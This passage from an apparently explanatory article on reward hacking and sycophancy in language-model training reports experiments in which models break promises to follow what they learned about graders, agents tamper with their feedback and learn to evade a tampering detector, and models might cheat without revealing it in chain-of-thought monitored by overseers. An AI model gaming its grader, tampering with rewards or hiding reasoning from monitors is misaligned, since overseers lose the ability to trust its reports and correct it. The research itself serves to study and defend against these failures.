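But both findings might instead reflect the model guessing what its testers want. A penalty for high scores is strange, and someone who had read about safety tests would recognise it as the subject of the experiment, so the model might underperform because the scenario seems to call for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of a malicious character in the model's reasoning, and the model passed a set of tests for broader misalignment. These results fit that explanation, though a model that was scheming carefully would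 presumably pass as well.

### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

Observation alone can't show whether a model's reasoning about graders affects what it does, because the model might mention a grader and then act as it would have anyway. To test for an effect, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model had learned about its grader and kept the task the same.

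Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models tend to recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

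The researchers included the leadership's opposite preference because, in early trials with only one preference, a model that learned that the grader liked some style of code might conclude that everyone else liked it too. It could then adopt the style to help the user. When the documents put the grader's and leadership's preferences in conflict, a model that follows the grader goes against the leadership.

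Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise. The last column gives the odds of breaking it in the first condition divided by the odds in the second.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
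|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. It followed the grader's preference over the leadership's in both conditions, even when the leadership supposedly wanted the promise broken. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

The team also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies at each of four points in o3's training and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. As o3's training progressed, the model on average increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of the other three. This makes it unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive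 to any authority.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect:

- The evidence for an increase comes from a single training run, and the researchers tested versions of o3 without safety training, not the model that people used.
- In the early version, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty. The documents therefore did more than change one belief.
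- The method partly failed a check. The researchers trained one model to please users, and on three of four sets of tasks it still leaned slightly towards the grader. They blame weak training of that model, which is plausible, since the method correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership.

A better check came from two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The researchers measured how much more often a model used a style when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the alternative. The difference was 86 percentage points for the cheating model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had already thought that the gpt-oss-120b version had a stronger tendency to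 cheat.

This experiment supports the central claim of the demand-characteristics account, that a model can act on what it has inferred about the scoring. But Orne's volunteers wanted to help the experimenter, whereas the late version of o3 had learned what OpenAI's leadership wanted and still followed an automatic grader. The grader could be considered the real experimenter in reinforcement learning, since it alone gives the rewards, but even then the model would be less like a volunteer trying to help than one using an answer sheet to score well.

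How far such behaviour extends to ordinary use is still in dispute. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes instilled by past rewards. It notes that models go on claiming success too readily even with users who plainly dislike it, whereas a model trying to please its judge would stop. In the discussion of the essay, Schoen pointed to the contrastive experiment as evidence that models do adapt to their graders. The author agreed that they do in some contexts, but doubted that this explains most of what users see. Both could be right, because the experiment tested models on programming tasks that resemble training, and a habit learned in training could persist elsewhere without any reasoning about a grader.

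The experiment doesn't rule out scheming either. A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from Apollo Research, suggests that current models mostly seek approval for its own sake. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* responds to people who describe o3 as merely seeking reward with "we can't tell what it is". The two kinds of model should behave differently once graders can no longer affect what happens to them, but to test this, researchers would have to convince a model that has learned to look for graders that none can affect it.

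## Trials of remedies: changing what the teacher and the learner can see

It may be impossible to convince a capable model that no grader can affect it, but developers still decide what the model and its graders see. Some remedies hide a cue, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Hans. Others give raters information they lacked, or stop relying on their judgment.

### Hiding the user's opinion

A model can follow a user's opinion only if it can detect one. Developers can delete the opinion before the model answers, or after it answers but before a reward model scores the answer. Before doing either, they should measure how much the opinion matters.

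In an invented example, a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and says he thinks it is, though it isn't. A reward model scores the same two answers three times: with the user's opinion shown, hidden, and reversed.

| Answer | Shown: "I think it is" | Hidden | Reversed: "I think it isn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (not visible) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Wrong (visible) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
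| Correct minus wrong | −0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Reversing the opinion changes the gap between the answers by 2.0 − (−0.6) = 2.6 points. This combines the effects of two opposite opinions, so each shifts the gap by 1.3 points on average. Compared with the hidden condition, the wrong opinion lowers the gap by 1.8 points, while the right opinion raises it by only 0.8. The gap in the hidden condition shows that this reward model can tell the answers apart without seeing an opinion. If that gap were zero, the reward model would depend on the cue as Hans did, and hiding the opinion would leave nothing useful to train on.

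If the strength of the KL penalty, β, is 0.2 and both answers start out equally likely, training on scores given with the opinion hidden would produce a policy that answers correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with 5% with the wrong opinion shown.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports a real test of this kind on models' answers. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and the researchers swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". They measured the model's preference in log-odds, the same scale as the gaps in the table. Swapping the labels changed GPT-4.1's support for the same position by 9.3 on average, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, by 16.1. If the two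 labels had equal and opposite effects, a change of 9.3 would take the odds from about 105 to 1 against a position to 105 to 1 in favour of it. The models had to answer in one word, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would in a full answer, where they could hedge.

The reversed condition is useful because it doesn't require knowing who is right. Studies with factual questions usually count agreement with a wrong opinion instead. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. Some of those models would have given the same wrong answer without being told the user's opinion, so the effect of the opinion itself is smaller than 63.7 points.

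#### Asking a model to ignore what it has seen

Telling the model to disregard the user's opinion would be much easier, but it worked badly. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user, with an average effect of −5.9. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left effects between 2.5 and 6.6. Qwen's effect stayed above 11 with every instruction.

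The researchers found the same weakness in a test of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. GPT-4.1's answers differed by 3.9 on average from those it gave when the prompt omitted the person's race and gender. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing these facts, the difference grew to 9.2. Even when they put a redacted version into the conversation and told the model to consider only that, the difference was 7.3. These instructions reduced some of the systematic favouring of particular groups, but they did not reproduce the decisions the model made when it lacked the information.

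Sending the redacted question to a fresh copy of the model worked. For the disputes, the researchers relabelled the accounts with random letters, as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The copy couldn't favour the user because the labels didn't show which person was the user. The researchers then gave the copy's verdict to the original model and let it make the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some sycophancy returned. Christian and Mazor call this "knowing sycophancy", which is a strong reading of a seven-point difference. In practice, the final decision should stay with the copy that doesn't receive the cue.

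Redaction is hard to do well. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted prompts about people, it never mentioned their race or gender, but when told to ignore those facts, it left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy of themselves without being told to, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. Some opinions also can't be removed without destroying the question. For example, a user who asks for comments on his own proof reveals that he probably thinks it's right.

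#### Hiding it from the reward model only

A reward model that isn't shown the user's opinion can't reward agreement as such, unless the answer reveals the opinion by starting with "You're right that". But the policy still has access to the opinion. If users are right 80% of the time and the policy on its own is right 60% of the time, a policy that copies the user gets more reward than one that answers on its own, even if this reward model is perfectly accurate.

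Hans had the same fault, since his rewards were accurate but he earned them by using the wrong input. Hiding the opinion from the scorer corrects the reward but doesn't change what the policy sees. Hiding it from the policy on only some of the training questions isn't a complete solution either, as the two-input example showed.

### Blinding the rater

A rater may know who wrote an answer, which answer came first, and which answer the developers expect. Authorship is easy to hide. Chatbot Arena, for example, hides the two models' names until the visitor has voted.

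Order is nearly as easy to deal with, because developers can collect judgments in both orders and average them. Order strongly affects some automated judges. Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order of the answers could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Averaging removes a constant advantage for the first answer, but it can't restore the information lost when a judge's choice depends almost entirely on position.

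Style is harder to hide from raters than a name because it is partly what they are supposed to judge. Tom Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that an assertive tone distorted annotators' perception of how many factual errors an answer contained. Developers could have another model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before anyone rates them, but the rewriter may add or remove errors. Raters could also no longer reward clear writing, and they would lose any honest expression of doubt, which they should want to reward.

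Blinding has changed conclusions in medicine and biology, but it may have less effect on ratings of language models, because raters who compare two anonymous answers have little basis for expectations about either one.

#### A rater who doesn't know the answer

A rater who doesn't know the right answer can't leak it, but also has nothing to check the learner's answer against. The programmers who evaluated programs in Wen and colleagues' study had this difficulty, and their judgments were less accurate after the model was trained with RLHF.

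How much a rater's mistakes harm training depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. Suppose he gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but makes a random mistake one time in five. A correct answer then earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. If his mistakes follow a pattern, such as trusting answers that cite statistics, the policy can learn to cite statistics. Keeping the rater ignorant can therefore remove a live cue but increase the reward for a proxy feature.

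Two people can split the jobs of talking to the model and marking its answers. One talks to the model without knowing the answer, and the other marks the transcript against an answer key after the model has finished, so the key can't influence the model's answer. This turns Pfungst's test without knowledge into a training procedure. It needs twice as many people and only works for questions whose answers somebody already knows, which excludes questions beyond any rater's ability.

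### Rating an action the agent did not take

Hiding information doesn't help if the learner can change the rating itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy for this problem. In ordinary training, an agent acts and then receives a rating of that action. If the action also interferes with the rating, the agent learns to interfere. Decoupled approval breaks the link by having the supervisor rate a different action:

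1. In the current situation s, the agent's policy π gives each possible action a probability.
2. The agent draws two actions from the policy independently, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k).
3. It carries out a, which may interfere with the feedback.
4. The supervisor rates k. The agent receives this rating plus any interference that a has caused.
5. Training changes the probability of k according to the rating received. It doesn't use the rating to reinforce a.

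Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its ratings. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and tampering gets 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to half of all ratings, whichever action the supervisor is rating. Ratings of working therefore average 1 + 5 = 6 and ratings of tampering average 0 + 5 = 5, so working keeps its one-point lead.

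The general proof uses the same cancellation. With policy settings θ, approval δ, interference c and a step size α, the update is:

θ_new = θ + α × (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Because a and k are independent, the average contribution of c is the average interference multiplied by the average of that factor. The factor averages to zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so they can't all rise together. The average contribution of c is therefore zero, leaving only the supervisor's approval.

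#### The test with the apples

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
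|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways of training an agent. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent disturbed them no more often than that.

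Most of the reduction in tampering came before the decoupling, however. The approval agents tried only to maximise the next rating, which already took later consequences into account, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks. They still tampered when they happened to pass them, and decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering.

In this experiment, the approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, not from a person, and the network rated proposed actions accurately. A human supervisor would have to imagine the consequences of actions that were never taken, which is harder than judging what actually happened. Uesato and colleagues also trained each agent for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise in this way.

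The proof also requires that interference raise every rating by the same amount. Putting the supervisor in a good mood meets this condition, because he becomes kinder about everything. But if an agent persuades him that flattery is good for people, only his ratings of flattery rise. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They suspect that the method can tolerate some of them if they are rare enough during training, but haven't proved it. This is a serious gap for language models, because they influence raters mainly through arguments for something in particular.

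### Waiting until the outcome is known

A person who rates advice as soon as he gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can distort his prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting the rating later. A customer talks to a chatbot, decides whether to buy something, finds out whether the product meets his needs, and only then rates the conversation.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers had another model simulate the outcome of the customer's choice without relying on what the chatbot claimed. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour. If the chatbot falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still doesn't have it.

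Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given after the outcome, then had 200 people shop with their help in a simulated store. Each person needed a product that met a requirement and had to ask the chatbot about features the store didn't display. Everyone rated the chatbot before buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and again afterwards. Buyers could then return the product. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

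| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. With the other chatbot, people did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a similar limitation, since it also measured immediate approval.

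Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, played the customer and gave the training ratings, so the experiment shows that people benefit from a chatbot trained this way, but not that human ratings would train it equally well. The chatbot's replies in the human study were written in advance. Shopping for a listed feature is also an unusually easy case, because the outcome is clear and immediate. The benefit carried over only weakly to sycophancy. On one benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the version trained with hindsight 66.7%.

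Ratings given in hindsight can also mislead a learner, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and the person who followed it may rate it harshly. This averages out over many cases, but the learner needs more ratings. Missing outcomes are a worse problem. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, as often happens in life. If a chatbot talked customers out of good purchases, they would not find out what they had missed, so they would not report any disappointment.

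### Helping the rater see more

Raters miss some faults that they would see immediately with more time or skill, and another model can help make up for the lack of both. In the simplest version, a model writes a critique of an answer and the rater reads it before deciding. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good program. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

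A critique gives the rater specific claims to check, so it can help someone who couldn't have found the problem alone. It helps less when checking a claim is as hard as the original task.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, in the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. The results depend on what the judge can't see:

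- Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.
- Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.
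- Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people written arguments for both answers to hard reading questions, followed by counter-arguments. Their accuracy was about the same as without any arguments.
- Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate beat answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

Debate most clearly helps when the debaters can show the judge evidence, such as a quotation from the story. It is less clear that debate helps a judge who already has the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Rater assistance for advanced models will often have to address this problem.

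Help from a model that argues only one side is riskier. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, the model argued only for the answer it had chosen, and judges accepted more of its wrong answers after RLHF. Adding an opponent seems to change the effect of training. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to win debates made an AI judge more accurate, while training a lone model to persuade the judge did not. But an opponent helps only if it can find the flaw and has a reason to report it. Two debaters that share a mistaken belief won't expose it, and a judge who likes confident debaters will reward confidence on both sides.

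### Replacing the rater with a check of the result

A program can replace the human rater when it can test the result. In Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation failure, a program could try to run a calculation on the graphics card, so nobody would need to interpret a log that shows no errors. The model could not then raise its score by agreeing with a rater's opinion or reading a rater's expression. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correctness itself can also make a model's wrong answers less misleading.

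The learner can still exploit any difference between what the check accepts and what its designer wanted. If a check runs a sorting program on ten fixed lists, a program that stores the ten sorted lists will pass. If the learner can edit the check, it can make everything pass. Even a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so somebody has to make sure the statement means what was intended.

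An agent can also learn to get past a second check added to catch cheating on the first. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise when an agent was moving the blocks that stored its feedback. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector reacted, and ended the episode if the detector was more than 50% sure. The agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The detector's accuracy on the first agent did not predict its accuracy on an agent trained against it, just as held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how well the reward models tested by Tien and colleagues worked.

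#### Why graders should not read the reasoning

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes the same pattern in language models. As OpenAI trained its agents with more reinforcement learning, they found more complex exploits that were harder to detect. The paper proposes monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the text it writes while reasoning, because it may write there that it intends to cheat even when the finished work looks fine.

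Letting the grader also read the reasoning and mark down any plan to cheat would reward the model for how its reasoning looks. The model can earn that reward by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn. The reasoning would become a proxy feature, and people who monitor it would lose their warning of cheating.

OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The Indian Express reported this recommendation in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It comes from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 for training its most advanced models. The grader scores the work, and a separate monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the reward. The drawback is that training can't directly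 correct bad reasoning that leads to an acceptable result.

Companies have found it hard to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning, but discovered that graders had seen it in some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but was more critical of Anthropic. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such errors, including one that exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Claude Mythos to the reward function and had also affected two earlier models. Software that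 hides reasoning from graders has to be checked like any other software, since a leak produces no obvious symptom.

Even if the grader never sees a model's reasoning, that reasoning may not stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training on text and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the results suggest that more capable models are harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

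Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest an extra stage of training for models whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. It rewards reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's own output. They report that this made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, one of them by training against a monitor. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't encourage the model to write reasoning that merely looks good to a monitor. However, the model could still learn to write reasoning that predicts its answer without revealing why it chose that answer.

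## Trials of remedies: changing how the reward model is trained

Developers often have to work with existing ratings. If the raters favoured long answers, it is too late to hide anything from them, but developers can still change what a reward model learns from their choices.

Most trials of these methods report accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. A higher score there doesn't show that a reward model has stopped using a cue, because the better answers may have the cue too. Testing the model on pairs where the worse answer has the cue would show this, but few trials do so. If designers test a method only on the cues they built it to remove, the results also don't show whether it works on other cues.

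### Answers borrowed from other questions

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that an answer's quality depends on the question, whereas many cues, such as bold type or a stock opening phrase, look the same whatever the question. Their method, robust reward model training, therefore adds comparisons between answers to different questions.

For each question, it takes the answer that raters chose, the one they rejected, and four answers from two other questions picked at random. It labels the new pairs by two rules:

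- An answer to the question beats a borrowed one, even if raters had rejected it.
- Two borrowed answers tie.

This gives eight pairs of the first kind and six of the second. Suppose that 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones use bold type. When only one answer in a rater's pair uses it, that answer wins 69% of the time (0.36 / 0.52). In the eight pairs of the first kind, the answer with bold type wins half the time, because the rejected answers now win too. Over all nine pairs that have a winner, the figure is 52%, so the reward model gains little by learning to favour bold type.

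Liu and colleagues tested this on 700,000 comparisons from eight public collections. They first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, one of Google's smaller language models, as the baseline. Most of the new pairs were too easy for this model to learn from, so they kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million comparisons in total for training the robust version.

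| RewardBench accuracy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Robust reward model | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The reasoning score fell by four points, which can't be seen from the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that such cues matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why the method wouldn't help there, but not why it lowered the score.

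They also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. Each reward model then picked the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which had the phrase added to the start at random. The robust model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did. Nothing in the method refers to this phrase, so the result is some evidence that the method works on cues its designers haven't listed. But the phrase was unrelated to answer quality in the test, so the test didn't cover cues that mark worse answers.

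Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that the added pairs entirely remove the influence of such cues, which seems too strong. In the raters' own pairs, bold type still predicts the winner 69% of the time. A flexible reward model could learn to score on-topic answers above off-topic ones, and to favor bold type when both answers are on topic. The more flexible learner in the theory section continued to rely on its cue in the same way.

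The method also can't address sycophancy. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote, and a borrowed answer rarely agrees or disagrees with anything in the question.

### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, deal with a single cue, length. Their reward model has two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, and training fits the sum Q + L to the raters' choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It also minimises an extra term:

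|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The lowest possible value is −1, when Q is unrelated to length and L tracks length perfectly. Developers then discard L and train the policy on Q alone. Any reward that an answer earns only for being longer can go into L, so that equally accurate answers get the same Q.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with many settings and compared them at equal answer length, using a language model as judge. Policies trained on Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty subtracted from its score. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short, but mostly by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

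Liu and colleagues ran ODIN on their own data as a comparison. They trained a policy with each reward model and had a judge compare each policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Reward model | Average answer, in characters | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| Robust | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

ODIN made the policy worse by the raw count but much better by the corrected one. Which figure is right depends on whether the longer answers were actually better, as they can be when they include a step that the shorter ones skip.

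Suppose two short answers have true quality 1 and 2, and two long ones have 2 and 3 because they explain more. Removing the correlation between score and length gives both groups the same average, so the long answers lose a point relative to the short ones. The best answer then ties with the better short one. If raters also overvalue length by a point, the method removes two points, because it can't distinguish the undeserved point from the deserved one.

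### Splitting the representation

ODIN works only for a cue that somebody can name and measure. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without the name. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder compresses h into two groups, 128 numbers meant for whatever determines the reward and 512 meant for everything else.
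3. The reward model computes its score from the first group only.
4. An extra output learns to predict the raters' choices from the second group, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.
5. A decoder rebuilds h from both groups, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

Put together, the encoder minimises

preference loss + a × (information in group 1) + b × (information in group 2) + c × (rebuilding error) − d × (loss of the extra output)

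where a, b, c and d set the importance of each part.

In their most informative trial, Yang and colleagues added the opening phrase that Liu and colleagues had used to 80% of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). In the test pairs, 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones had it.

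| Reward model | Accuracy without the planted phrase | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| ODIN, set to discard the phrase | not reported | 66.7% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

When only one answer in a pair contained the phrase, the ordinary model probably chose that answer nearly every time. If the phrase appeared independently in each test answer, 42% of the pairs had it in only one answer. A model that always chose that answer would be right on half of those pairs, and with 70.6% accuracy on the rest, it would score about 62% overall.

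CausalRM lost less than two points, even though it was given no information about the phrase. It also beat the version of ODIN that was given this information. As in Liu and colleagues' test, though, the phrase was uninformative rather than misleading. Yang and colleagues call it a sycophantic artifact, but "Sure, here is the response:" doesn't express agreement with anyone's opinion, so the trial provides little evidence about sycophancy.

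It is not obvious why the method works. A cue that predicts the raters' choices lowers the preference loss, so training favours putting it in the first group. Step 4 also pushes the cue out of the second group, because nothing in that group is allowed to predict the choices. A strong cue therefore meets every requirement for counting as relevant. The limit on information in the first group might exclude a weak cue, but the planted cue was very strong.

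*ODIN* cites a proof that no method can separate such factors without labels or further assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors are recoverable, but they assume data from varied settings in which only the irrelevant factors change. A single collection of ratings, in which raters have the same habits throughout, probably doesn't meet that assumption.

Another of their tests bears on whether the method also discards useful information. They changed only the final answer in maths solutions from right to wrong. CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. At least for mathematics, then, the method made the reward model more sensitive to correctness and less sensitive to length.

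### Penalising several cues at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, return to named cues but handle many together. Their method, PRISM, measures each cue in every answer. Simple rules count length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as tone and sycophancy from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the loss for a comparison is

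−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between reward and each cue)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar amounts of every cue and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K requires the reward model to separate answers with similar cues by a wider margin, which it can't do using the cues. The second part directly penalises rewards that rise or fall with a cue.

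Ye and colleagues kept both λs at 0.1 or below, so the first part is weak. When the scores in a pair already differ by one point, it increases the pressure to widen the gap by at most about 7%. Most of the effect presumably comes from the correlations.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same collection of comparisons and 87.0% for the best rival method. The second benchmark, RM-Bench, is more useful here because it varies style separately from correctness. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs. Hard pairs reverse the cue by giving the wrong answer the more elaborate style.

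| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |

PRISM has the best average of the 13 models compared, but it does worse than guessing on the hard pairs. Its score falls 44 points from the easy pairs to the hard ones, slightly more than that of Skywork's model, which used no such penalty. The other models were trained on different data, so the table doesn't show how much PRISM improves on an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. It does show that a reward model can have the best average on a benchmark and still score style above correctness when the two conflict.

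This is hard to reconcile with another of Ye and colleagues' results, that PRISM's rewards on the same benchmark have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. One possible explanation is that rewards also vary from question to question, so a correlation over all answers can miss a preference for the longer answer to each question. Another is that the model relies on formatting, such as headings and bold type, which was not one of the cues measured.

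Ye and colleagues also treated GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness as a shortcut. But helpfulness is a large part of what the raters were supposed to reward, so penalizing it works against the purpose of the reward model. The published scores combine all the cues, so they don't show whether this did any damage. Penalizing lists is a milder problem, though Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people like lists about as much as reward models do, so the penalty would make a reward model's preferences less like people's.

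### Reward models that ignore the picture

Some reward models judge answers to questions about an image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that these models were almost as accurate without the image. They trained reward models on three collections of comparisons, then trained and tested others with every image removed. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average.

One example is the POVID dataset, where the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. These insertions often added descriptions irrelevant to the question, so a reward model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant descriptions without checking them against the picture. Length was not the main explanation, because the text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of the answers.

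The shortcut failed on new data. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the collection they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. On those two, they were on average 39.5 points less accurate when a text-only model chose wrongly than when it chose correctly. The cases it got wrong amount to a test with the cue reversed, because the text pointed to the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues turned the text-only model into a remedy. They train it alongside the main one and multiply the main model's loss on each comparison by

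text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

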